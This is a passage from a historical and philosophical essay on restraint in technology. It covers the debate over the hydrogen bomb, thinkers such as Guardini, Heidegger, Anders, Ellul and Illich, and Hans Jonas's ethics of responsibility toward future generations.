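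Scientists who wanted to object also met resistance from other scientists. When Szilard circulated a petition that summer, Oppenheimer talked Teller out of supporting it. In an account by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Teller recalled Oppenheimer telling him that scientists had no business meddling in politics. Protagoras had described a division of labour in which experts supply the skill and everyone helps decide how to use it. The physicists still supplied the skill, but they were expected to stay out of the decision, and the public did not know that one was being made.

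### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Teller and others responded by proposing a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to heat deuterium until its nuclei fuse. Adding more deuterium makes the explosion bigger, and deuterium is cheap, so the only limit on the bomb's power is what a ship or aircraft can carry.

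The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met on 29 and 30 October under Oppenheimer's chairmanship. The eight members present unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The same report recommends more atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the members were not asking for disarmament. It also supports tests of a "booster", which uses a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient.

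The committee members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority annex that rejected it without conditions. They wrote that it might become a weapon of genocide, and hoped that American restraint would set an example. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Unlike the majority, they tied renunciation to a Soviet response by proposing that the United States invite other countries to make the same pledge.

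Fermi and Rabi's ethics conflict somewhat with their condition, because a weapon that is evil in any light is still evil when another country builds it. But their proposal had a practical advantage, since a pledge would not have to rest on trust alone or require inspectors inside the Soviet Union. Nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one, and they thought other countries could very probably detect the test.

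The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against proceeding with the Super. In Lilienthal (1949), *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, Commissioner Henry Smyth argued that a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean, who disagreed, feared that publicly renouncing the weapon could give the Soviet Union a monopoly. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Commissioner Lewis Strauss wrote that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. He accepted that the Super was a weapon of mass destruction on an unprecedented scale, but pointed out that the atomic bomb had been one too.

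The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed forces, made the case that persuaded Truman. The table shows their case alongside the two annexes.

| | Majority annex | Fermi–Rabi annex | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason | The danger to mankind outweighs any military gain | Starting the programme would be wrong in principle | Sole Soviet possession would be intolerable |
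| Recommendation | Never produce the weapon | Renounce it and invite others to pledge the same | Find out whether it is feasible |
| If the Soviet Union goes ahead | Atomic bombs are enough for reprisals | Detect the test and rely on atomic bombs | American abstention will not have prevented it |

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, reconstructed Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1982. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the question for seven minutes. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They nodded, and he said that in that case "we have no choice". That day he announced that work on the bomb would continue, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

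Besides his advisers' answer, Truman's conclusion depended on two assumptions, that the Russians would build the bomb if they could and that their having it alone would be intolerable. He had good grounds for the first. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the physicist Igor Tamm and his students had joined a Soviet study of the hydrogen bomb in June 1948. Bundy also notes that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for expecting Stalin to follow an American example. The second assumption was more doubtful, since the United States already had a large and growing stock of atomic bombs.

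Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he saw but should have seen a third, a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Fermi and Rabi's idea could easily have become such a ban, which would have let both sides continue their theoretical work. Nobody presented this option to Truman. The discussion was secret and rushed, and its participants had come to regard one another as enemies. The chance was also brief, because a ban could prevent the weapon only if it came before the first successful test. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, saw this in early 1952 and took his case to the secretary of state, but got no further.

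### York's case for waiting

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American nuclear weapons laboratories, later asked what Truman would have risked by taking the committee's advice. The main tests were these:

| Date | Country | Test |
|---|---|---|
| May 1951 | United States | First experiments with fusion, including the booster |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first true hydrogen bomb: 10 megatons, but too heavy to be a practical weapon |
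| November 1952 | United States | "King", a fission bomb of half a megaton |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4", about 0.4 megatons, partly from fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", 15 megatons, in a form that aircraft could carry |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First true Soviet hydrogen bomb, above 1 megaton |

The Soviet test of 1953, known as Joe 4, came only nine months after the American Mike test, which made the race look very close. But York (1975) explains in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that Joe 4 was not a true hydrogen bomb. It used a lot of fission fuel to burn a little fusion fuel, whereas Mike used a small fission explosion to set off a fusion explosion that designers could make as large as they liked.

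York assumes that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have begun a crash programme only after detecting Joe 4 in August 1953. Mike had come about thirty-three months after Truman's order. At the same pace, the United States would have tested a hydrogen bomb in the spring of 1956, and York thinks that better computers and the booster tests might have brought the date forward to late 1955. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union tests its own hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as it really did, so the two countries' tests fall within months of each other. Turning a test into a usable arsenal takes years, and in the meantime the United States would have had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, as well as King.

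York thinks the Soviet test would more likely have come in 1957 or 1958 without Mike, because Mike showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed. He puts the chance that American restraint would have led to an agreement well below 50 percent, but thinks an agreement would have been valuable enough to justify a small risk.

Wellerstein broadly accepts York's conclusion but questions the dates. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the design behind Mike in early 1951 while working in the crash programme, and might have taken longer without the programme. York's worst case also relies on hindsight, because it uses the real date of the Soviet test. In January 1950 Truman had to allow for a Soviet bomb that came much sooner.

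Bundy finds York's technical argument persuasive but not his political one, since any president who had held back alone would have suffered terribly at home after an apparent Soviet breakthrough. Andrei Sakharov, a student of Tamm's who later helped design the Soviet bombs, believed that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed ahead in either case. His view counts heavily against the majority's hope of setting an example. It weakens York's estimate of the risk much less, because York had already assumed that the Soviet Union would press ahead.

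### Holding back without knowing what rivals will do

York's argument suggests that a party unsure of its rival can safely wait if it has something to fall back on should the rival go ahead, and if it would find out in time to respond. The United States probably met both conditions in 1949, since it had atomic bombs and could detect tests. The French physicists of 1939 met neither, because they would have learned that a rival had broken the pact by reading the rival's paper, too late to claim the credit themselves.

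In practice, people mostly treated uncertainty as a reason to go ahead, whether they doubted that a weapon could be built or feared that it could. In 1939 physicists refused to withhold their fission results because a bomb seemed unlikely. In 1944 Rotblat kept working in case the Germans had found a shortcut, and in 1950 Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb because the Russians might succeed in building one. Szilard was unusual in treating an unproven danger as a reason to hold back.

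No government tried unilateral restraint in these cases, so they do not show that it fails. Surveys of weapons programmes that states cancelled offer better evidence on whether it does.

### "Technically sweet"

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held hearings on whether Oppenheimer could keep his security clearance. One of the charges was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. He testified that when people come across something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about its use only once they have made it work, and that this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. He also doubted that the committee's 1949 report would have had the same tone if its members had known then what they knew by early 1951, when Teller and Ulam had found their design.

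Oppenheimer's remark was about what scientists want, though people often quote it as a statement of technological determinism. An elegant solution makes scientists eager to see it work, whatever they think of its use. This eagerness is a form of the desire to know, which Aquinas thought needed moderating. Oppenheimer traced the trouble to that desire, but the philosopher Günther Anders soon attributed it to people's inability to imagine the effects of what they make.

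The remark is hard to reconcile with the majority annex that Oppenheimer had signed. A bomb that might become a weapon of genocide is more dangerous if it works, so a better design should have strengthened the objection. Perhaps the signatories had relied more than they realised on the hope that it would not work. A more charitable explanation is that a workable design also made a Soviet bomb more likely and so changed the strategic question. Oppenheimer was also defending himself against the charge of obstruction, and had reason to make his earlier opposition sound less absolute.

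The Chicago scientists had already discovered a practical drawback of arguing only after technical success. By the time they made their case in June 1945, they had largely finished the work that gave them influence, and the decision had passed to people who did not need their consent.

Oppenheimer lost his clearance. Gordon Gray, who chaired the board that heard the case, dismissed the charge about the hydrogen bomb as irrelevant. But he held that anyone advising on such matters must genuinely believe that the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces to be safe, a standard that, Bundy observes, President Eisenhower would not have met.

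## Guardini, Heidegger, Anders, Ellul and Illich on limiting technological power

Oppenheimer blamed the bomb partly on scientists' eagerness to see an elegant idea work. Between 1951 and 1973, five European-born thinkers looked for causes that affect everyone who lives with machines, and proposed remedies ranging from spiritual discipline to a speed limit. Romano Guardini blamed undeveloped character, Martin Heidegger a way of seeing things, Günther Anders the limits of imagination, Jacques Ellul the pursuit of efficiency, and Ivan Illich the scale of modern tools.

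### Power over one's own power

Guardini was a Catholic priest and philosopher who taught in Berlin until the Nazis dismissed him. In his book *Power* (1951), he defines power as the ability to move reality. As Greisch (2021) explains, this requires both real energy and someone who is aware of it and gives it a purpose. A landslide has energy but no such awareness or purpose, so it has no power in Guardini's sense. Because power has no purpose of its own, whoever uses it is responsible for the purpose they give it.

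Guardini thought people had gained enormous power over things and one another without gaining the conscience or strength of character to use it well, a complaint Pope Francis later took up. Bergson had said much the same about a body too large for its soul, but Guardini also explains why so few people notice. In English extracts printed in Oasis' *Power as Obedience*, he observes that modern people use power eagerly but prefer to call it utility, welfare or progress, and so govern "without developing a corresponding ethos of government". His plainest example is the anonymous business corporation.

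Guardini hoped for a new kind of person who would have power over his own power. A German magazine feature, *Muss der zukünftige Mensch durch Askese sein Selbst überwinden?* (2018), reprints the passage. Guardini writes that such a person would regain a sense for asceticism, because he would know that nobody can rule anything without also ruling himself. Guardini denies that human drives are naturally in good order, and he calls it cowardice to believe that they are, because it means looking away from the evil in them. The self-rule he describes is closer to Aristotle's continence than to temperance. He admits that the picture is utopian, though he thinks some utopias are early sketches of what is coming.

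Guardini's reasons were religious. He believed that people hold power only on loan from God and must account to God for it. Because Christ had supreme power and chose to live as a servant, Guardini considered humility a virtue of the strong. His practical proposals were modest. *The question of technology as power in Romano Guardini* stresses education that teaches young people to judge for themselves and to distrust ready-made recipes. The Distributist Review's *The Power of Humility in the Technocratic Age* takes his asceticism to mean detachment, "at least in spirit", from gadgets, which would not require giving any of them up.

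In a reply for the German feature, the philosopher Antonio Lucci objects to the idea of overcoming the self. *Askesis* is Greek for exercise, and Lucci thinks exercise forms a self rather than defeating one that already exists. Guardini could probably accept much of this.

Guardini would find it harder to answer a political objection that Greisch draws from two later thinkers, Hannah Arendt and Michel Foucault. Arendt held that power arises when people act together, and Foucault found it spread through countless relations of reward, surveillance and discipline. If they are right, much power has no single holder who could master it by mastering himself. A saintly director of Guardini's anonymous corporation, for example, might change its course for a while, but the shareholders could replace him.

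### Saying yes and no to devices

In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger accepts that technology is a means to human ends but thinks this definition misses what is new about modern technology. He compares an old windmill with a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The miller uses the wind when it blows and does not store its energy. The plant's engineers treat the river as a supply of water pressure, which they convert into electricity and send wherever it is needed.

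Heidegger calls anything that people see in this way standing-reserve, meaning stock kept ready to be ordered. He calls the whole outlook *Gestell*, which his translator renders as enframing. He feared that people would come to see one another as stock too, and he noticed that they already talked about human resources. He writes that a forester may walk the same path as his grandfather but now works to supply cellulose to the paper industry, whether he knows it or not. Heidegger fears that people will forget they could see the world in any other way, and he insists that "what is dangerous is not technology".

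Heidegger's contrast between old and new machines is too sharp. Medieval millers stored energy on a small scale by damming streams to make ponds, so that they could grind when they chose.

In October 1955 Heidegger gave a speech in his home town of Messkirch to honour a local composer, Conradin Kreutzer. In it he distinguished two kinds of thinking, both of which he considered necessary. Calculative thinking is working out the most promising and economical way to achieve a given purpose. Meditative thinking is reflecting on what the whole activity means. He thought people were giving up meditative thinking.

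Heidegger recommended releasement (*Gelassenheit*), a word that medieval mystics had used for letting go of the world. He thought people should say yes to using devices but no to being dominated by them, and stay free enough to put any device down at any time. The gardener in the *Zhuangzi* refused the well-sweep because he feared what it would do to his heart. Heidegger would have let him use it, as long as he could go back to the jug without distress.

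This kind of restraint limits people's attachment to machines and does not require them to leave any unbuilt. Heidegger doubted that people could hold back anyway, and told his audience that no group of statesmen, scientists or industrialists could slow or direct the course of the atomic age. He was at least partly wrong, because eight years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. He also said that once the danger of a third world war had passed, thoughtlessness would be a far greater danger than that war. This is hard to accept, because thoughtlessness, unlike death, can be reversed.

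The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, asks whether Heidegger's enframing is only an attitude or is also part of how engineers design devices. If it is only an attitude, people could have a free relation to technology without changing any technology. Feenberg thinks a generation of environmental campaigning has refuted that idea. He has a point, since people who live near a factory breathe its smoke whatever their attitude to it.

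Feenberg also reads Heidegger as a fatalist. Thomson considers this an exaggeration in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, and Heidegger does write that the modern way of seeing is "never a fate that compels". But the Messkirch speech gives Feenberg some support. Heidegger seems to have thought that people were free in how they related to technology but largely unable to steer it, which is close to technological determinism about the machines themselves.

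### Making more than anyone can imagine

Günther Anders was a Jewish philosopher who studied with Heidegger and fled Germany in 1933. His main work, *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), includes a long essay on nuclear weapons and "apocalypse blindness", his term for the failure to take in a danger one knows about.

Anders attributes this blindness to what he calls the Promethean gap. Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* quotes his description of it as a difference "between our action and our imagination". People can now make and do far more than they can picture or feel. Someone who kills with a sword sees the result, but a bomber crew may kill a hundred thousand people, and nobody can feel a hundred thousand times the grief that one death causes.

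Guardini blamed weak character, whereas Anders thought that even decent people were limited in what they could imagine. This limit had always existed, but it did little harm while people's tools were weak. If he is right, appeals to conscience will often fail, because conscience responds to what a person can imagine. He also thought that people were not nearly frightened enough of nuclear war, and Hans Jonas later gave fear a central place in his own ethics.

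Anders therefore asked people to train their moral imagination, because he believed that feelings can stretch with practice. According to Schraube, Anders directs this exercise at things more than at people's motives. He thought that human action had moved into products, so that a device has a principle of action, or secret maxim, built into it. He advised people to work out what these maxims are and to have only those things whose maxims they could adopt as their own. For example, the maxim of a bomb that can only destroy whole cities is that it is acceptable to kill everyone in a city. Few engineers would say this aloud, and Anders would ask why they are willing to build the bomb. Aquinas had reached a similar conclusion about craftsmen who make things that nobody can use without sin.

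It is not clear how far imagination can stretch. If the limit is as basic as Anders believed, training may move it only slightly. People also do not always need to picture a harm to prevent it. A health official can act on a table of deaths without mourning each one. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* points out that Anders exaggerated on purpose, as a philosophical method, so it is hard to know which claims he meant literally.

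The decision to build the hydrogen bomb also fits Anders's theory poorly. The scientists who advised against it and Lewis Strauss, who wanted it, all foresaw how destructive it would be, and they disagreed mainly about what the Soviet Union would do. Imagining the destruction more vividly would not have settled that question, and might even have strengthened the case for building the bomb, since Truman's advisers could also imagine one falling on New York.

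Anders's book has recently found new readers in English. The socialist magazine Against the Current (2026) praised the translation but called his critique pessimistic, and the conservative journal Public Discourse (2026) found the book "most welcome".

### Being able to and declining

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay Protestant theologian, used the word *technique* for any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, including advertising and office management as well as engines. In *Perspectives on Our Age* (2004), Ellul argues that power now lies in technique rather than in capital, where Marx had found it. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* describes a conference whose editor called for reason to take control of technology. Ellul sent a long essay in which he doubted that anyone could still control it.

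Singbo (2020), in *Philosophical and Theological Contributions by Romano Guardini and Jacques Ellul*, explains two of Ellul's reasons. First, each technique has good and bad effects that nobody can separate, so good intentions in using it are not enough. Second, people have come to treat technology as sacred, which stops them from criticising it.

Ellul's response was an ethic of non-power, which he set out in *Theology and Technique* (2024), a book he drafted in the 1970s and left unfinished. As Singbo summarises it, power is the ability to do something, powerlessness is the inability to do it, and non-power is having the ability and choosing not to use it. A country that has the engineers and uranium to build an atomic bomb but declines to build one is practising non-power. Powerlessness, such as that of a country without engineers or uranium, cannot be an ethic because it is not a choice.

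A single act of non-power is an act of restraint, but Ellul wanted non-power to become a way of life, and he hoped it would counter rivalry in business and scientific research. His model was Jesus, who told Pilate that his followers would have fought for him if his kingdom had been of this world. Ellul also argued that unlimited growth is impossible in a finite world, so people have to set limits. That is a good reason to limit the total use of land, fuel and metal, but it does not show which particular powers to decline, since making a dangerous poison may take very little of any of them.

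Ellul's diagnosis makes his remedy hard to carry out. He writes that anyone who uses technology today also serves it, and that the technical system has changed the people inside it. If so, it is unclear how they could freely refuse. Ellul answers that freedom comes from God, which offers no obvious way out for readers who do not share his faith.

The example of Jesus is also hard to extend to governments. Jesus accepted his own death, but a government that declines a weapon puts its citizens at risk. Ellul's ethic is therefore much easier to defend for a person than for a state in a prisoner's dilemma.

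### The real speed of a car

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest who ran a research centre in Mexico, made the most practical proposal of the five. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he counts schools, hospitals and roads as tools. He calls a tool convivial if people can use it for their own purposes without becoming dependent on experts. He and Valentina Borremans had first set out his analysis of limits to industrial growth in a paper for a meeting of Chilean socialists and other Latin Americans.

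Illich argues that useful tools can pass two thresholds. After the first, they help people a great deal. After the second, as *Imagination lost* (2022) explains, they have grown so large that they frustrate the purpose people made them for. In medicine, his first example, he dates the first threshold to about 1913, when a patient began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a trained doctor, and the second to the 1950s, when he thought medicine had begun to create new kinds of illness.

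He supported the idea with a calculation about cars in *Energy and Equity*, an essay first published in Le Monde in 1973 and reprinted in Illich (1978). The typical American man, he says, spends more than 1,600 hours a year on his car. According to a passage quoted by Resilience, this includes driving, sitting in traffic, parking, and working to pay for the car, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. In return he travels 7,500 miles, which works out to about 4.7 miles an hour, a little faster than a brisk walk.

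The real speed is *D* / (*t* + *C*/*w*), where *D* is the distance, *t* the hours spent in the car, *C* its yearly cost and *w* the owner's hourly wage. If the driver averages 25 miles an hour on the road, he spends 300 hours at the wheel. For simplicity, the other 1,300 hours can all count as work to pay for the car. The table compares this driver with some others, and with people who walk at 3 miles an hour or cycle three to four times as fast. It leaves out the time needed to earn the price of a bicycle.

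| Way of travelling 7,500 miles in a year | Hours | Real speed (miles per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Car, on Illich's figures | 1,600 | 4.7 |
| Imaginary car that arrives instantly, at the same cost | 1,300 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary car, owner with twice the wage | 950 | 7.9 |
| Ordinary car, owner with ten times the wage | 430 | 17.4 |
| Walking | 2,500 | 3 |
| Bicycle | 625 to 833 | 9 to 12 |

Even an infinitely fast car would hardly help the typical driver, because most of the time he devotes to his car is spent earning the money to pay for it. A higher wage would help him much more. This fits Illich's claim that beyond a certain point, using more energy increases both inequality and inefficiency. He thought that the United States and Mexico had both passed that point, although the United States was nearly ten times as rich.

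On these figures, a car still saves 900 hours a year over walking the same distance. But people without cars do not walk 7,500 miles a year, because they live closer to the places they need. Illich estimates that societies without a transport industry spend 3 to 8 per cent of their time on travel, compared with 28 per cent in America. The comparison is fair only if the extra miles are worth little, but many of them take people to better jobs or distant relatives. Illich would reply that cars created much of the need for those miles by spreading cities out until nobody could manage on foot, which he calls a radical monopoly. This reply is reasonable for commuting but weak for visits to relatives who live hundreds of miles away.

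Illich did not object to machines in general. He praised the bicycle because a cyclist goes three or four times as fast as a walker and uses a fifth of the energy. He wanted communities to set the limits politically, in three steps. People would first accept that energy use per person needs a limit. Researchers would then find the range in which the threshold of harm lies. Finally, each community would decide how much inequality, hurry and outside control to tolerate. He placed the threshold for traffic at about 15 miles an hour.

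The main weakness of Illich's proposal is that few voters would accept that limit. Once people have built their lives around cars, the majority has good reason to vote for faster roads. Illich knew that timing mattered. Cayley's *Illich as Revolutionary* recounts his hope that two-thirds of humanity could still avoid the industrial age by choosing a different balance at once, but they did not. China, whose cheap, durable bicycles Illich had admired, is now the world's largest market for cars.

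### Whether they treat technology as one thing

Feenberg complains that many scholars after the Second World War treated technology as a single force, whether they praised it for modernising society or blamed it for a crisis of culture. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek makes a related charge. According to *What Things Do* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accuses Heidegger and Karl Jaspers of "transcendentalism", which means mistaking a condition that technology depends on for the whole of technology. For example, someone looking through a telescope need not see the stars as a stock of resources, even if nobody would build a telescope without an outlook that treats nature as calculable.

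The practical complaint is that such theories cannot help anyone choose between designs. Suppose engineers are comparing two dams, one that blocks migrating salmon and one with a channel that lets them pass. Heidegger's analysis applies equally to both, since both make the river a supplier of power. Guardini would want the engineers to be responsible people, and Ellul would remind them that either dam will do some harm, but neither point helps them choose.

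Anders does better because he starts from a particular object when he looks for secret maxims. He could say that the first dam is built on the maxim that the fish do not matter. Illich does better still because he compares tools by what they do to people's time, energy and independence. A commentary also called *Tools for Conviviality* (2022) stresses that, for Illich, good intentions cannot make just any tool convivial. Illich therefore agrees with Feenberg that a change of attitude is not enough.

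Guardini and Ellul might answer that advice about designs is useful only to a designer who has the strength to refuse. Gongshu Ban, who built the siege ladders for Chu, conceded that the war was wrong but would still have let the king use them. He lacked the will to withdraw his work, and better advice about design would not have given it to him.

Studying devices one at a time can also miss their combined effects. A designer may find that each new model of car is safer and cleaner than the last, and never ask how many cars a city can hold. Illich's thresholds cover that question, but researchers can usually locate a threshold only after some society has crossed it. That may be tolerable with traffic, where a city can close streets and build cycle paths, but thresholds are much less useful for a technology whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

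## Hans Jonas and the duty to limit collective power

Hans Jonas wanted an ethics for mistakes that might leave nobody alive to learn from them. Illich's thresholds would come too late for such mistakes. Jonas was a German Jewish philosopher who studied under Heidegger, left Germany after the Nazis took power and never forgave Heidegger for supporting them. He taught in New York from 1955.

Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, argues that humanity must limit its own collective power. According to *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*, the book sold more than 200,000 copies in Germany alone. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, notes that Jonas half-heartedly complained that the book owed this success less to its philosophy than to circumstances such as the rise of Green politics. Its main argument runs as follows:

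1. Earlier ethics dealt with actions whose effects stayed close to the person acting, in both time and place.
2. Modern technology has effects that spread across the planet, build up over generations and may be irreversible.
3. People's ability to predict these effects lags behind their ability to cause them.
4. The effects could include the end of humanity, or of any life worth calling human.
5. Nobody may stake the existence or the essence of humanity.
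6. Where so much is at stake, people should therefore give a bad forecast more weight than a good one, and hold back.

### Action that outruns foresight

*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), an essay whose argument Jonas reused in the book, begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in praise of human cleverness. The chorus describes people crossing the sea, snaring birds and wearing away the Earth with their ploughs, but it calls the Earth deathless and unwearied. Jonas argues that because nature seemed impossible to harm, ethics covered only how people treated one another. Rules such as "Love thy neighbour" applied to people who were alive at the same time and usually close by. People needed only ordinary good sense to follow these rules, and nobody blamed them for the distant effects of a careful, well-meant act.

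Technology changes this because its effects accumulate. Each generation inherits a situation that the one before it never faced, so experience becomes a poor guide. One farmer's well hardly affects the water table, but ten thousand wells can dry out a region for the farmers' grandchildren, even if no farmer did anything his neighbours would have called wrong. Jonas worried more about this kind of slow damage than about nuclear war, which people already feared.

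Jonas draws too sharp a contrast with the past. Plato's *Critias* describes hills near Athens that had lost their trees and soil, and Tartaglia feared in the 1530s that better gunnery might destroy the human species. But the cannon of his time could not have done that, and Jonas's argument requires only that people now have that power.

Jonas concludes that people have a duty to find out what their technology will do. Since they can never find out enough, "ignorance of the ultimate implications becomes itself a reason for responsible restraint". Ignorance alone cannot justify restraint, because people may know just as little about the results of holding back. The argument also needs Jonas's fifth step, that there is something nobody may stake, whatever the possible gain.

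Jonas says "essence" as well as "existence" because he also fears technologies that change human beings. He discusses drugs and electrodes that control behaviour, genetic redesign, and treatments that stop ageing. If people stopped dying, he argues, they would have to stop having children, and there would be no new people to see the world for the first time. He says he is raising a question, not giving a verdict, though he admits to a bias.

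### A new imperative beside Kant's

Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Someone who makes a promise he means to break fails this test, because if everyone did so, nobody would believe promises. Jonas objects that the test cannot protect the future, because a person can without contradiction want people now to live splendidly and humanity to end soon afterwards.

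Jonas therefore adds his own imperative, which he words in several ways. The plainest version is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth".

| | Kant's imperative | Jonas's imperative |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be consistent | The principle of an action with itself, if everyone followed it | The effects of an action with human life in the future |
| Whom it mainly addresses | Individuals | Those who make public policy |
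| Period it considers | The moment of choice | An open-ended future |

Chernilo thinks Jonas is closer to Kant than he would like to admit, because Jonas mainly wants to preserve future people's chance to govern themselves. Kant called it a crime against human nature to prevent later generations from settling questions by their own public reasoning.

The new imperative is mainly for governments, but elected officials answer to people who can vote. "The unborn are powerless", as Jonas puts it, and by the time they could complain, those responsible would be dead.

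### Fear as a way of finding out

In 1972 Jonas doubted that fear could fill this gap. He thought fear worked well enough when people expected to suffer the harm themselves, but not when the harm was distant, and he wondered whether anything short of a sense of the sacred would work. By 1979 he had decided that people could cultivate the right kind of fear. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, describes two duties that follow. People must use science and imagination to work out what might happen to later generations, and then let the thought affect them.

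Jonas proposes a "heuristics of fear", a method by which people discover what they value by considering threats to it. He argues that people know what they do not want much sooner than what they want. His example is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. A reader who recoils from its drugged and contented citizens discovers that she cares about something besides contentment. An imagined future can serve this purpose even if it is unlikely, as long as it is possible.

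This is more demanding than ordinary advice about fear. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, gives the example of a child whose fear of monsters under the bed does not fit the facts. Jonas thinks people can also be at fault for not feeling a fear that does fit the facts.

But recoil is not always a reliable guide. Haldane had pointed out that people greet many inventions with disgust and then get used to them. A reader in 1800 might have recoiled just as strongly from heart transplants. Fear can suggest what is worth protecting, but people need another way to check whether it really is.

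### The priority of the bad forecast

Jonas also argues that decisions should give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", because the stakes are enormous and predictions are poor. He does not claim that the bad forecast is more likely to be true. At the end of the book he admits that this rule is one-sided, and defends it with Aristotle's advice to lean away from whichever fault one is more prone to. He thought his own age was much more prone to hope.

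He also defends people who warn of disasters that never happen. They speak to prevent the disaster, so mocking them for being wrong would be unjust, and "to have been wrong may be their merit". This is fair to people whose warnings worked, but a needless warning looks much the same afterwards, which makes it hard to learn whose warnings to trust.

The rule rests on an absolute prohibition against making humanity's existence or essence "a stake in the hazards of action". Bacon had failed to count the chance of such a harm. Someone who reasons by expected value does count it, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Jonas refuses to make this calculation when the harm is the end of humanity.

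Suppose engineers have bred a soil microbe that would permanently improve harvests everywhere. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would instead kill all plants, and everyone with them. Suppose also that humanity's whole future is worth 100 without the microbe, 110 if the microbe works, and 0 if everyone dies.

| | Chance that the microbe ends humanity | Score if humanity survives | Expected value |
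|---|---|---|---|
| Release the microbe | 1 in 10,000 | 110 | 109.989 |
| Do not release it | None | 100 | 100 |

Releasing the microbe has the higher expected value, and would until the risk reached about 9 per cent. Jonas's rule forbids releasing it whether the risk is 9 per cent, 1 in 10,000 or one in a billion. Most people would probably agree with Jonas at 9 per cent but find him too strict at one in a billion.

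The two approaches come closer to agreeing if the benefit is temporary. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a thousand centuries, each worth 100, and the microbe would add 10 to one of them. The gain is 10, and the expected loss is also 10, from a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 100,000. If the future is any longer, the release has a negative expected value, and both approaches count against it. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who write on risks to humanity's survival, later drew attention to how much a longer future increases such a loss.

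Jonas's position is also stronger when such gambles are repeated. If people accepted ten thousand separate gambles like this one, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all, even though each might look worth taking.

Jonas allows one exception, which appears in *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)*, a set of German extracts from the book. People may sometimes stake everything to avert the greatest evil, but never to bring about the greatest good. If a plant disease were about to starve everyone and the microbe were the only cure, people could release it. Jonas thought the exception did not cover the great ventures of technology, because they are meant to improve on what people already have. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* presents his rule as an answer to "rampant meliorism", the belief that people must better the human lot at all costs.

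But a technology that is only an improvement in a rich country can be a rescue in a poor one, where better harvests may save a child's life. Chernilo similarly asks how much sacrifice Jonas may demand from people who cannot lead a decent life now, and whose only way out may be to use up resources that later generations will want. Jonas's rule doesn't settle this question unless humanity itself is at stake.

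### Power over power

Jonas doubted that people still controlled their technology. In a passage quoted in *The Notion of Power in Hans Jonas' Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (Rosół, 2020), he distinguishes three degrees of power. The first is people's power over a nature that seems inexhaustible. In the second, that power gains its own momentum and compels its supposed owners to keep using it. The third, which people now need, is power over the power that compels them, so that they can limit themselves before nature limits them.

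The owners of a fishing fleet, for example, can at first catch as much or as little as they like. Then they borrow money for larger boats and have to catch more every year to repay it, even as the fish disappear. They have the third degree of power if they can agree on a limit and enforce it. Rosół counts any tool use, even by dolphins, as the second degree, but this understates the compulsion Jonas describes, since a dolphin can drop its tool whenever it likes.

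Guardini had also called for power over one's own power, but he placed his hope in a new kind of person. Jonas looked to public policy because one person's restraint, such as a single fishing captain staying in port, would achieve very little. His account of compulsion resembles Dafoe's argument that competition forces people to adopt new tools, but Jonas did not think this compulsion made restraint impossible. Before his book appeared, a small group of biologists had already shown some of this third degree of power by pausing certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974.

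### Purpose in nature and the newborn child

Jonas still had to explain why humanity ought to continue. He thought religion had lost the authority to settle this, so he looked for an answer in biology.

Unlike a stone, an animal must keep taking in new matter or it will die. Jonas infers that even the simplest living thing acts to preserve itself, so purposes exist in nature and not only in human minds. He then claims that having purposes is good in itself, and infinitely better than having none. Because only humans can take responsibility for this good, he concludes that humanity ought to continue. Young, in *Hans Jonas*, summarises the foundation of this argument as nature's "volition" towards the evolution of conscious life.

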